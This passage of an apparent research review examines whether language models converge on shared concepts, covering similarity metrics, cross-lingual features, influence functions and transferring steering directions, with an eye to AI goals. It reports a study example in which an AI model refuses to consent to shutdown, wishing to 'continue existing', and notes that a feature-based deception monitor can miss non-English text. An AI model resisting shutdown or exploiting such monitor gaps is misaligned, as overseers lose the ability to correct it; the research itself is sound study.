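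Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, may move a model's concepts further from people's. If a model is rewarded only when a proof checks, its training does not favour proofs that people can follow, just as AlphaZero's training did not favour quick wins. Direct evidence about language models is thin. In the studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, training models to follow instructions either made them slightly more similar to the brain or made no significant difference. But that kind of training mostly teaches a model to give answers that people want, which is quite different from rewarding whatever works. OpenAI found that later training in reasoning tended to erase the effects of documents about AI behaviour. This is suggestive, but it concerned behaviour, not concepts. A more direct test would measure the same model's resemblance to people before and after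 a long period of reinforcement learning.

New concepts also need not replace old ones. AlphaZero had many human chess concepts as well as its own, and under Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, a model can know far more than a person and still determine the person's natural concepts. The pointers problem makes this important, because a model can pursue what people value only if it has some equivalent of their picture of the world. If people label the training examples using their concept of harm, that concept at least has the advantage of fitting the labels wherever they apply it correctly. A reward from a proof checker or a finished task doesn't give any human concept this advantage.

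## Does measured similarity between models grow with scale?

Huh and colleagues predicted that models become more alike as they improve. In 2026 several research groups tested this by measuring the similarity of many models, often using the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions and many of the same models, and reached different conclusions. They disagreed mostly about how to score similarity. A score can rise because larger models share more, or because larger models score higher regardless of what they have learned. Step 1 of the four-step argument about scale requires that larger models share more.

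### Why larger models score higher by chance

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares two models' whole kernels, or similarity tables. It first centres each model's vectors by subtracting their average. It then treats the two tables as long lists of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √( Σᵢⱼ K_A(i, j)² × Σᵢⱼ K_B(i, j)² )

The result is 1 if the tables are proportional. CKA is a global measure because it uses every pair of inputs, while the mutual nearest-neighbour score is local.

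In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that CKA gives higher scores to wide models, those with many numbers in each vector. Suppose two models give random vectors to the same 1,000 inputs. If the vectors have many entries, any two vectors from the same model are almost at right angles. Each model's table then has large numbers on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and nearly zero everywhere else. The two tables match well, although neither model has learned anything. For n inputs and vectors of d independent random numbers, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d), which is close to d/n for narrow models. The expected neighbour score is k/(n − 1) at any width.

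| Entries in each vector | CKA by chance, 1,000 inputs | Neighbour score by chance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary in fewer independent ways than they have entries, so their chance scores are usually lower than these.

Depth also inflates scores, because Huh and colleagues reported only the best score among all the layer pairs. Suppose chance scores between the layers of two unrelated models average 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If each model has one layer, the expected score is 0.05. With ten layers each, there are 100 pairs, and the best of 100 independent, normally distributed scores averages about 0.075. With 32 layers each, the best score averages about 0.082. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but it still grows with depth, and deeper models tend to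 be wider as well.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They match each photograph with a random caption, which destroys any real relationship, and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layer pair. After many shuffles they take a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

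For example, suppose a pair of small models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a pair of large models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.36. The calibrated scores, 0.20/0.90 and 0.14/0.64, are both 0.22, so the apparent rise came entirely from chance.

Gröger and colleagues recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby inputs, and found no similarity above chance. So the models' representations became more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

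The paper found little evidence of global convergence but did not rule it out, and a correlation of 0.45 is still above zero. It did establish that raw CKA scores should not be compared across models of different sizes.

### How near a neighbour is

Koepke and colleagues questioned the surviving finding, that models agree on an input's nearest neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 images, an input's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. For a photograph of a car, the collection might contain only a few other cars, so a vision model and a language model would pick the same ones. In a collection of millions, the two models can make different but reasonable choices. The vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

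They tested this by adding more images and captions to the collection being searched. With k = 10, the score for the vision model DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models from the same medium still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so a harder test doesn't push all scores towards zero.

The score across media stayed stable as the collection grew, provided k was kept at 1% of it. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Huh and colleagues had been testing fairly broad neighbourhoods. The trend with capability also depended on this proportion. In a collection of a million items, stronger language models no longer matched DINOv2 better at k = 10, but they did at k = 10,000.

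This is a serious limitation for an argument about goals, because "harmful" and "sounds illicit" apply to mostly the same requests. A model organised around one of these concepts could share nearly all its broad neighbourhoods with a model organised around the other. The two would differ on details such as where they place the nurse's question about a lethal dose.

Some of Koepke and colleagues' results don't fit easily with their description of the two media as sharing coarse structure and organising fine detail differently. On ImageNet photographs with long captions, they used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which checks whether two models rank all the distances between inputs in the same order. Across media, RSA reached 51–58% of the level found between vision models. Within single classes, such as photographs of one breed of dog, it reached 77–85%. If the disagreement were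 only about fine detail, the within-class figure should have been the lower of the two.

### Whether the trend has levelled off

Koepke and colleagues also checked the prediction against newer models, using 55 language models and the original Wikipedia images. They fitted a line to the results for Huh and colleagues' models and extended it to language models that beat the strongest of those on at least one test. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average similarity for every model. It kept some predictive value on two measures of everyday language prediction. Leaving out models with extra training after pretraining did not change these results, nor did using larger versions of DINOv2.

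Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that Wikipedia captions affected the results because they are short and often say little about the picture. Across 21 language models, the correlation between knowledge-test scores and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia data. On photographs with careful, detailed descriptions written by people, it was 0.66, with or without calibration. It was still 0.59 after another model shortened the descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so how clean the descriptions are seems to matter more than how long they are.

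I don't think this result fully answers Koepke and colleagues, because the 21 models include old and weak ones as well as recent ones, and a curve that rises and then flattens can easily produce a correlation of 0.66. The result does show that noisy captions can hide a trend. Herbst and colleagues also found no significant relationship between similarity and performance in school mathematics, one of the skills that Huh and colleagues had linked to similarity. Their highest similarity scores across media were just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 within one medium.

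### Who is near whom, and how far apart

Gröger and colleagues had contrasted a local measure, the neighbour score, with global ones such as CKA. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these measures also differ because the neighbour score depends only on which inputs are neighbours, while CKA also depends on the sizes of the numbers in the table. The trend might therefore have disappeared under CKA because CKA is global, or because it is sensitive to distances.

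To separate these explanations, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They chose the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the earlier example of five photographs, the vision model and the language model both have a tree that runs from snowfield to wolf to dog to cat to sofa. The two trees agree on all four links, although the links differ in length.

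On the same 204 pairs, agreement between trees remained after calibration and generally increased with the models' capacity. You et al. then reduced the credit for each shared link according to how much its length differed between the two models. A link whose length differed by 10% kept 91% of its credit under a lenient setting, 39% under a stricter one, and almost none under a very strict one. They applied the same settings to shared neighbours. For both trees and neighbours, the increase with capacity flattened as the settings became stricter.

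The scores had to fall, because the stricter settings give less credit for the same mismatch. The flattening is more informative. It suggests that the important distinction is between relations and distances, and that models may still converge on a global arrangement if distances are ignored.

Shi and colleagues weakened the global half of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. All four links in the five-photograph example are nearest-neighbour links. In real pairs of vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. Agreement between trees therefore mostly measures the same thing as the neighbour score with k = 1, which would explain why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between agreement on trees and agreement on neighbours. The remaining shared links,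 which join clusters, were more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size.

### When calibration removes too much

Shi and colleagues also re-examined the calibration itself. Shuffling produces a threshold close to the highest chance score of *any* layer pair. That pair need not be the one with the highest real score. Here is an invented example in which each language model has two layers and both are compared with one layer of a vision model:

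| | Smaller language model | Larger language model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer: real score (chance score) | 0.40 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.10) |
| Second layer: real score (chance score) | 0.35 (0.30) | 0.48 (0.45) |
| Best score after calibration | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| First layer calibrated alone | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The best score comes from the first layer in both models, but the threshold comes from the second layer. The calibrated result goes down even though the first layer has become more similar to the vision model.

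To see whether this matters in practice, Shi and colleagues measured CKA in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with a vision model, averaged over the vision models. A value of 1 means that larger models always scored higher.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
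| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived in Pythia, the one family in which the real scores grew faster than the highest chance score. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They also used *debiased* CKA, a version of the measure with an expected score of zero for unrelated models at any width, and calibration barely affected its trends. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

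Their explanation does not account for the LLaMA-1 family. They predicted that calibrating each layer pair *before* choosing the best would preserve the trend there, but it reversed the trend. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also have only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

A more worrying result is that the trend can apparently reverse depending on how researchers handle a few extreme values. Huh and colleagues cap unusually large activations before comparing vectors. With this step, and at a fixed layer, both CKA and the neighbour score rose with model size in the BLOOMZ family, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. When Shi and colleagues rescaled the vectors to the same length without capping them, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. The reversal affected even the neighbour score, which researchers had treated as the more robust measure.

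They had a milder objection to Koepke and colleagues' results, which was that adding images while holding k at 10 changes what the score measures. The ten nearest neighbours are then closer to the input, so the score falls at least partly because it measures agreement at shorter distances. This is true, but two identical models would score 1 at every distance, so the fall still counts against full convergence.

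### Comparing language models with each other

All these comparisons cross from text to images, which makes agreement hard to achieve. For goals, agreement among language models may be more relevant.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, avoided both chance effects by using debiased CKA and comparing layers at the same relative depth. They studied 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each of 1,456 words, they calculated the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They compared the arrangement of these directions across families. Similarity reached 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. Within a family, similarity rose by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters, but most of the increase came from models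 below about a billion parameters, and similarity levelled off after that.

Part of the 0.78 similarity doesn't depend on what the layers have learned. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the layers of ten models with untrained ones and kept only the trained vectors that score each word at the output, similarity was still 0.57.

A high overall score can also hide local disagreement. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models with a form of RSA that can focus on nearby sentences. Agreement was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods, which covered 0.5% of the sentences. This is consistent with Gröger and colleagues, who found the best evidence for convergence in neighbourhoods. They measured whether agreement increases with capability, and it can increase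 even where it is low. Wu and Khosla did not test for a trend.

The finding hardest to reconcile with the convergence hypothesis comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026). They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they also measured similarity between untrained copies, whose parameters were still random. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that the networks start out similar because they share a design, and that training makes them less similar.

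The comparison used raw CKA, and with 800 problems and thousands of entries in each vector, chance could account for much of the untrained models' score. But chance can't explain the neighbour scores, which were 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, when chance would give less than 0.01. I suspect that untrained networks partly preserve similarities in the text. Two problems that share many words will tend to get similar vectors even from random layers, and the 800 problems came from four sources with different formats. Either way, high similarity between two models does not show that they learned the same thing. The comparison also does not show whether trained models become more alike as they grow.

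Usama and Chang also asked whether similarity extends to reasoning. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models were also more similar on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), and the gap was similar when they added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. In mathematics, however, the models were more alike on the problems they solved, perhaps because arithmetic has fewer correct methods.

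The drop to 0.274 depends heavily on how one divides the layers, since the same paper reports an average of 0.917 for "deep" layers in another comparison. Murphy and Brostow's results also show the opposite trend, with the directions that influence output becoming more similar in later layers. But the distinction between taking in a problem and acting on it is useful, because two models could represent a request in almost the same way and still differ about whether to refuse it.

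### What would settle the dispute

The evidence still supports Huh and colleagues' claim that models trained only on text and models trained only on images have far more similar representations than chance would produce. On a lenient test, this similarity is higher for more capable language models. Their larger claim, that whole kernels are converging, has been neither solidly supported nor refuted. Gröger and colleagues have shown that raw scores exaggerate the trend, but not that global convergence is absent. Koepke and colleagues have the best case on fine detail, because similarity across media is low at that level and nobody has shown that it is growing.

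A better test would use debiased CKA and the neighbour score together, at layers chosen in advance, and report the results with and without capping large activations. It would also vary one part of scale at a time, whereas most of these studies rank models by test scores or compare families in which size, design and training data change together. The Pythia models are a good starting point because they share their training data and differ in size, but they are small by current standards. The test would also have to scale up the vision models, since a fixed vision model may limit how closely any language model can match it.

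The rival claims predict different results. If whole representations are converging, debiased CKA should rise with model size, and so should the neighbour score, even when k is a tiny fraction of the collection. If only neighbourhoods are converging, the neighbour score should rise while CKA stays flat. If models share only broad categories, any rise in the neighbour score should disappear as k becomes a smaller fraction of the collection, and agreement across media should stay well below agreement within one medium, however large the models become. Murphy and Brostow's study comes closest to this design for language models, and they found a plateau.

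For trained goals, the choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of similarity score. Captioned photographs contain few cases that separate harm from its proxies. Researchers could run the same comparison on requests that separate the two, such as the nurse's question and the would-be poisoner's dryly worded one, and see whether different models' groupings of these requests become more alike as the models get larger.

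## Do larger models share more features across languages and media?

Researchers can also test a single model by giving it the same text in two languages, or a word and a picture of the same thing, and checking whether the same features become active. For trained goals, this tests step 1 more directly than comparing separate models does, because the hopeful argument depends on larger models being more likely to have a language-independent concept of harm.

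### One circuit in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced part of the model with a more readable imitation built from 30 million features, and drew a graph of which features influence which. They then checked the graph by changing features in the real model.

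The graphs for the three languages are very similar. In each, the shared features for smallness and oppositeness together activate features that promote words for "large". Other features track the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text, and determine whether the answer is in English, French or Chinese. The groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled as multilingual contained 27 features. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in all three graphs.

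The researchers tested this account with three swaps. First, they changed the operation by suppressing the "opposite" features and activating "synonym" features that they had found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Next, they changed the operand by replacing the features for smallness with features for heat, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Finally, they replaced the features that track the language, which changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

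The swaps are better evidence of a shared concept than overlap alone, because features taken from an English sentence had the same effect in a Chinese one. However, the synonym features began to take over only when amplified to about four times their normal strength, although this threshold was similar in all three languages. The step from "opposite" to "large" also seems to depend on the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, and the method does not explain attention. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and these examples are among the successes.

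### Counting shared features

To find out how general this is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. If A and B are the sets of active features for a paragraph and its translation, then

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. Suppose that an English paragraph activates 500 features and its French translation 400, and that 300 of these are the same. The two together activate 600 different features, so the overlap is 0.5. An unrelated French paragraph with 400 active features might still share 100 with the English one, an overlap of 0.125, because some features respond to things like punctuation. So the researchers also measured unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

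Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. Anthropic reported that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese, and for French and Chinese, two pairs that do not share an alphabet.

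People usually cite this result for the claim that larger models have more universal concepts, but it compares only two models, which isn't enough to show whether a trend continues. The models may also differ in training data and training length, and researchers have to learn a separate dictionary of features for each model, which can affect the count.

Anthropic later noticed that the overlap also rises with the length of the text. This could be an artefact, for example if features unrelated to meaning become active somewhere in any long text. Or the model could build up a fuller understanding as it reads. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences overlapped more than the first ones. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first ones. Both results favour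 the second explanation, but they also mean that overlap figures from texts of different lengths aren't comparable.

A better test of the effect of size uses Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert text from one alphabet to the other without changing any words, but language models break the two versions into entirely different tokens. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared features in five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, using 30 sentences, a rewording of each, and unrelated sentences.

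| Pair of sentences | Overlap, 270 million parameters | Overlap, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence in both scripts | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| A sentence and its rewording in the other script | about 0.48 | about 0.48 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Size seems to have an effect, although the second row appears to show otherwise. In the smallest model, a rewording shared only slightly more features with the original than an unrelated sentence did (0.48 against 0.42), so most of that overlap had nothing to do with meaning. In the largest model, the difference was about 0.27. Larger models seem to have more specific features, so unrelated sentences share fewer of them, while sentences that mean the same thing stay similar. Karne suggests that larger models also become more sensitive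 to the exact choice of words, which would lower the overlap in the second row.

The study compares five model sizes instead of two, but it covers only one family of models and varies the script, not the language. Results across languages and families are less consistent. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares the circuits that models use to make verbs agree with their subjects in different languages. In some families, these circuits became more similar across languages as model size increased, but in others the similarity flattened or barely changed. Higher accuracy in a language was not reliably associated with more similar circuits.

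*ATLAS* (2025) adds evidence from performance by measuring how much training on one language helps or harms a model in another. Larger models gained modestly more from pairs of languages that help each other, and were harmed much less by pairs that interfere. Model size had a larger effect than the amount of training. These results fit with larger models sharing more features across languages, but interference could also fall because a larger model has more room to keep two languages apart.

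### Which training texts affect an answer

An older result approached abstraction from the training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, asked which training texts had most raised the probability of a given answer. Retraining a model without each text would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect with an *influence function*:

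influence of text z = ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

Here θ is the model's parameters, f is the log probability of the answer, and p(z) is the probability the model gives to the training text z. The last factor is the direction in which training on z moves the parameters, and the first is how the log probability of the answer changes as the parameters move. The matrix H describes how steeply the training error rises in each direction, so H⁻¹ shrinks parameter changes that would sharply raise the error on other training data. Computing H exactly is impossible for a large model, and much of the paper is about approximating it.

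In one test, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, saying it would like to "continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with this exchange. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which were used to "existing under their own authority". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential text described a man close to death in a desert.

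The same shift appeared with an arithmetic problem about a girl selling hair clips. One influential text for the small model was a legal document about clips in a lift, while one for the large model was a worked calculation of the average number of friends in a group. The models differed less on simple factual questions. When asked how economists measure inflation, even the small model drew on texts that contained the answer.

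Grosse and colleagues then translated two of their English test exchanges into Korean and Turkish. For each model, they took the ten English texts that most influenced the original exchange and measured their influence on the translations. This influence was negligible at 810 million parameters and grew steadily through models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. Four model sizes give better evidence of a trend than the comparison between Haiku and one smaller model, though the test covered only two exchanges and two languages.

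The influence of a text fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order, which fits badly with the idea that the models had learned abstract facts. A person who reads that Canberra is the capital of Australia can answer both "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which country has Canberra as its capital?". If a model stored the fact as a relation between two concepts, a text with either order should help with both questions.

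Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that influence functions poorly predict the effect of retraining a neural network, and that their version approximates a more limited, local change. They could search only a fraction of the training texts, and they studied models before fine-tuning. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, later tested such methods on several tasks and found that the methods did poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian (H⁻¹) and to the definition of influence functions itself, because a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

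This makes the ranking of any single text hard to trust. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss, since random errors are unlikely to replace church history with stories about the fear of death. But the approximation might fail differently in models of different sizes, and the researchers chose which examples to display.

### Size, training time and the mix of languages

A model's features can become more shared across languages during training, without the model getting bigger. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) followed BLOOM models with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, and a smaller model of their own, through pretraining. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", they looked in many languages for the neurons whose activity best predicted that a sentence contained the concept. Early in training, the best neurons for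 a concept differed from language to language. By the end, an average pair of languages shared about a sixth of their top 500 neurons in the smaller BLOOM model. Nearly all the change came in the first quarter of training.

They also switched on the 500 "earthquake" neurons they had found with Spanish text and let the model write freely. After 10,000 training steps, the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish, while after 400,000 steps it still wrote about earthquakes but mostly in English.

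Riemenschneider and Frank explain this as compression. A model with limited capacity doesn't have room for a separate concept of a house for each language, so it merges them. If that is right, we would expect larger models to share less, because they have more capacity and so less need to merge concepts. The two researchers cite earlier work suggesting that too many parameters can make a model less multilingual. Perhaps larger models share more because they usually train on more data, or because training favours simple solutions, as Huh and colleagues argue. To settle this, researchers would need to compare models of several sizes, trained on the same data, at the same points in training.

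*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks a BLOOM model with about a billion parameters, using a tool that learns a single dictionary of features across several stages of training. The features that mattered most for grammar tasks overlapped more between languages as training went on. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, which share a script, overlapped most, while Arabic and Hindi overlapped less. Later in training, Arabic shared more features than Hindi, possibly because Arabic made up 5% of the training data and Hindi 2%.

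Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied the mix of languages directly. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up anything from 20% to 90% of the text. They then scored how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the languages:

score = −(1/log 5) Σ p log p

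The sum runs over the five languages, and p is each language's share of the texts on which the feature is active. A feature active only on Arabic scores 0, one equally active in all five languages scores 1, and one split evenly between French and German scores 0.43. In the 12-layer models, scores were highest in the middle layers whatever the mix. The 4-layer models did not show this pattern, so it may require some minimum depth, but given enough depth, a model with 178 million parameters was large enough to show it.

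Models can evidently form shared features without being very large or training on data balanced across languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Aya 23, in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. Both had features for grammatical number, gender and tense that worked in many languages. When they removed only these multilingual features, the accuracy of classifiers that detected the grammatical concepts fell almost to chance in every language. They conclude that even models trained mainly on English can develop such features.

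### Whether models think in English

A model that represents several languages in a shared way might favour none of them, or it might in effect translate everything into English first. Wendler and others (2024) found evidence for something close to the second idea by decoding a model's middle layers as if they were its final output. For prompts in other languages, English words appeared in these layers before words in the output language did. Schut and others (2025) also found a bias towards English-like representations regardless of the input language.

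Lindsey and colleagues think that Claude 3.5 Haiku has multilingual features and uses English as its default output. The features that promote "large" had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its translations, and answers in other languages depended more on extra features that select the language. If a shared concept of largeness is connected most strongly to the English word, that would also explain the earlier observation that decoding the middle layers produces English, even though the concept isn't specific to any language.

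Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated the two by copying activations between prompts. They looked for texts that a model handled well in one language and badly in another. They then copied the vector at the end of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied a vector from an unrelated text.

In a 34-layer Gemma model, copying the layer-16 vector from a successful English translation to a failing prompt made that prompt produce English too. A vector from an unrelated sentence worked as well as one from the same sentence, so at that layer the vector carried an instruction to write English but nothing measurable about the content. Information about the content appeared at layer 17. On four-choice reading questions, copying the vector from the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while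 copying from a different question left accuracy at about chance. The model settled on languages other than English only around layer 24. Two other models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, showed the same three stages in the same order.

These results fit the idea that English is a default output language better than the idea that models translate into English and then think. But they concern a single position at the end of the prompt, so they are weaker evidence about how a model represents the words before it. Harrasse and colleagues provide further evidence that English isn't necessary. They trained a model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, and its middle layers were as multilingual as those of the other models.

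A concept can be shared between languages and still take its boundaries mainly from English. If a model merges the Swahili word closest to "harm" with the English one, a single feature may serve both languages but cover what English writers would call harm. Riemenschneider and Frank's model gives some reason for concern, because the neurons they found using Swahili text did not make it write in Swahili at any stage of training.

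### Features for words and pictures

The classic examples of features shared between text and images come from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and others at OpenAI described a CLIP neuron that responded to photographs of spiders, an image of the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. This neuron is in the part of CLIP that processes images, so the "text" is writing inside a picture. The sharing also caused mistakes, such as CLIP identifying an apple as an iPod when the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. A model cannot tell a thing from its name using only a feature that responds equally to both. If a model's refusals depended on such a feature for violence, the word alone might also trigger them.

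Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature is a stronger case, because Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionary only on text, yet the feature responded to photographs of the bridge. They also found a feature for secret backdoors in computer code that activated on pictures of devices with hidden cameras. Code and cameras look nothing alike, so this feature seems to track something like covert access in both text and images.

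There is much less evidence that sharing increases with model size across media than across languages. The examples are striking, but they come from individual models and lack the kind of count that Karne made for two scripts. The rising similarity between separate text and image models also suggests a trend, but it concerns which inputs each model represents as close together, not whether one model uses the same feature for both media. Training a model on captioned pictures also directly favours connections between the two media.

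### Shared features that do not work alike

Many features remain specific to one language, including some that *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identifies in a Llama model with a billion parameters. This does little to weaken the claim that models share concepts across languages, since a model needs some way to represent which language to write in. The claim would be weakened more if the shared features worked differently in each language.

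Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on school mathematics problems that a model could solve in six languages. In their dictionaries, at most 128 features can be active at once. They took the features active on the same problem in two languages, replaced their values in one language with those from the other, and measured how much the model's next-word prediction changed per feature swapped. If the features are interchangeable, the prediction should hardly change.

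They then trained a second kind of dictionary, with an extra incentive to represent the same problem in the same way in every language. This increased measured similarity between languages at almost every layer of every model. It did not always make the shared features more interchangeable:

| Model | Features shared between languages, ordinary dictionary | Layers where the second dictionary made swaps less disruptive |
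|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | about 11–15%, rising to 50–62% in deeper layers | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | about the same | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 1–17% | mainly the first 6 of 20 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

In Gemma, similarity went up and the swaps became more disruptive at every layer, so a higher overlap score does not by itself show that a model uses the features the same way in both languages. The shared features did carry some of the content, since swaps between translations of the same problem usually disturbed the model less than swaps between different problems.

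The shares in the first column don't follow model size in any simple way. The two Qwen models have almost identical shares although one is more than twice as large, while three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters range from under 10% to over 90%. All the models are small, so the table cannot rule out a trend among larger ones. The share also depends on the dictionary. With the second kind, Phi's share rose from 1–17% to 9–39%, although Phi itself had not changed. Differences between dictionaries could therefore partly explain a difference between two models whose dictionaries were learned separately, such as Haiku and its smaller relative.

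Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that average overlap can hide differences between languages and scripts. In the largest Gemma 3 model, English sentences and reworded Russian translations had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Karne then selected features that were active on both versions of a sentence and had a label describing its content. Another AI model writes these labels from examples of what activates each feature. These features failed to activate on Serbian translations up to four times as often as on reworded English. They also failed up to 1.35 times as often when the same Serbian words were written in Cyrillic rather than Latin script.

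The features performed worst on the forms of language that the model had probably seen least in training, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Someone using a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model could therefore detect deception in English and Russian but miss it in Serbian, and they couldn't tell this from the label.

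## Do probes, steering vectors and attacks carry over between models?

A safety team that finds a direction for refusal or deception in one model would like to reuse it in the next. Trying this also tests the claim that models share concepts. If two models hold the same concept in the same way, a tool built on one should work on the other after a simple translation. A similarity score shows that two models arrange some inputs alike, but not that either model uses the arrangement.

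### How to carry a direction across

Because two models' activations have unrelated coordinates, researchers first fit a map between them. They run both models on the same inputs, record one vector from each model for every input, and find the matrix W and constant c that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖W aᵢ + c − bᵢ‖²

Here aᵢ is the source model's vector for input i and bᵢ is the target model's. Most studies add a small penalty on the size of W (ridge regression) so that W doesn't fit noise. The researchers then multiply the source model's direction by W, add the result to the target model's activations on new inputs, and see whether the target model's behaviour changes.

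In an invented example, models A and B each have two activations, and both read the same four questions:

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2.1) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1.9) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1.1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0.9, 0) |

Going from question 2 to question 1 moves A by two units along its first axis and moves B by (0, 4), so one unit along A's first axis corresponds to (0, 2) in B. Similarly, one unit along A's second axis corresponds to (−1, 0) in B. The least-squares map therefore turns a direction (x, y) in A into (−y, 2x) in B. If A's refusal direction is (1, 1), the map turns it into (−1, 2). Copying (1, 1) into B unchanged would push B in a direction about 72° away from (−1, 2).

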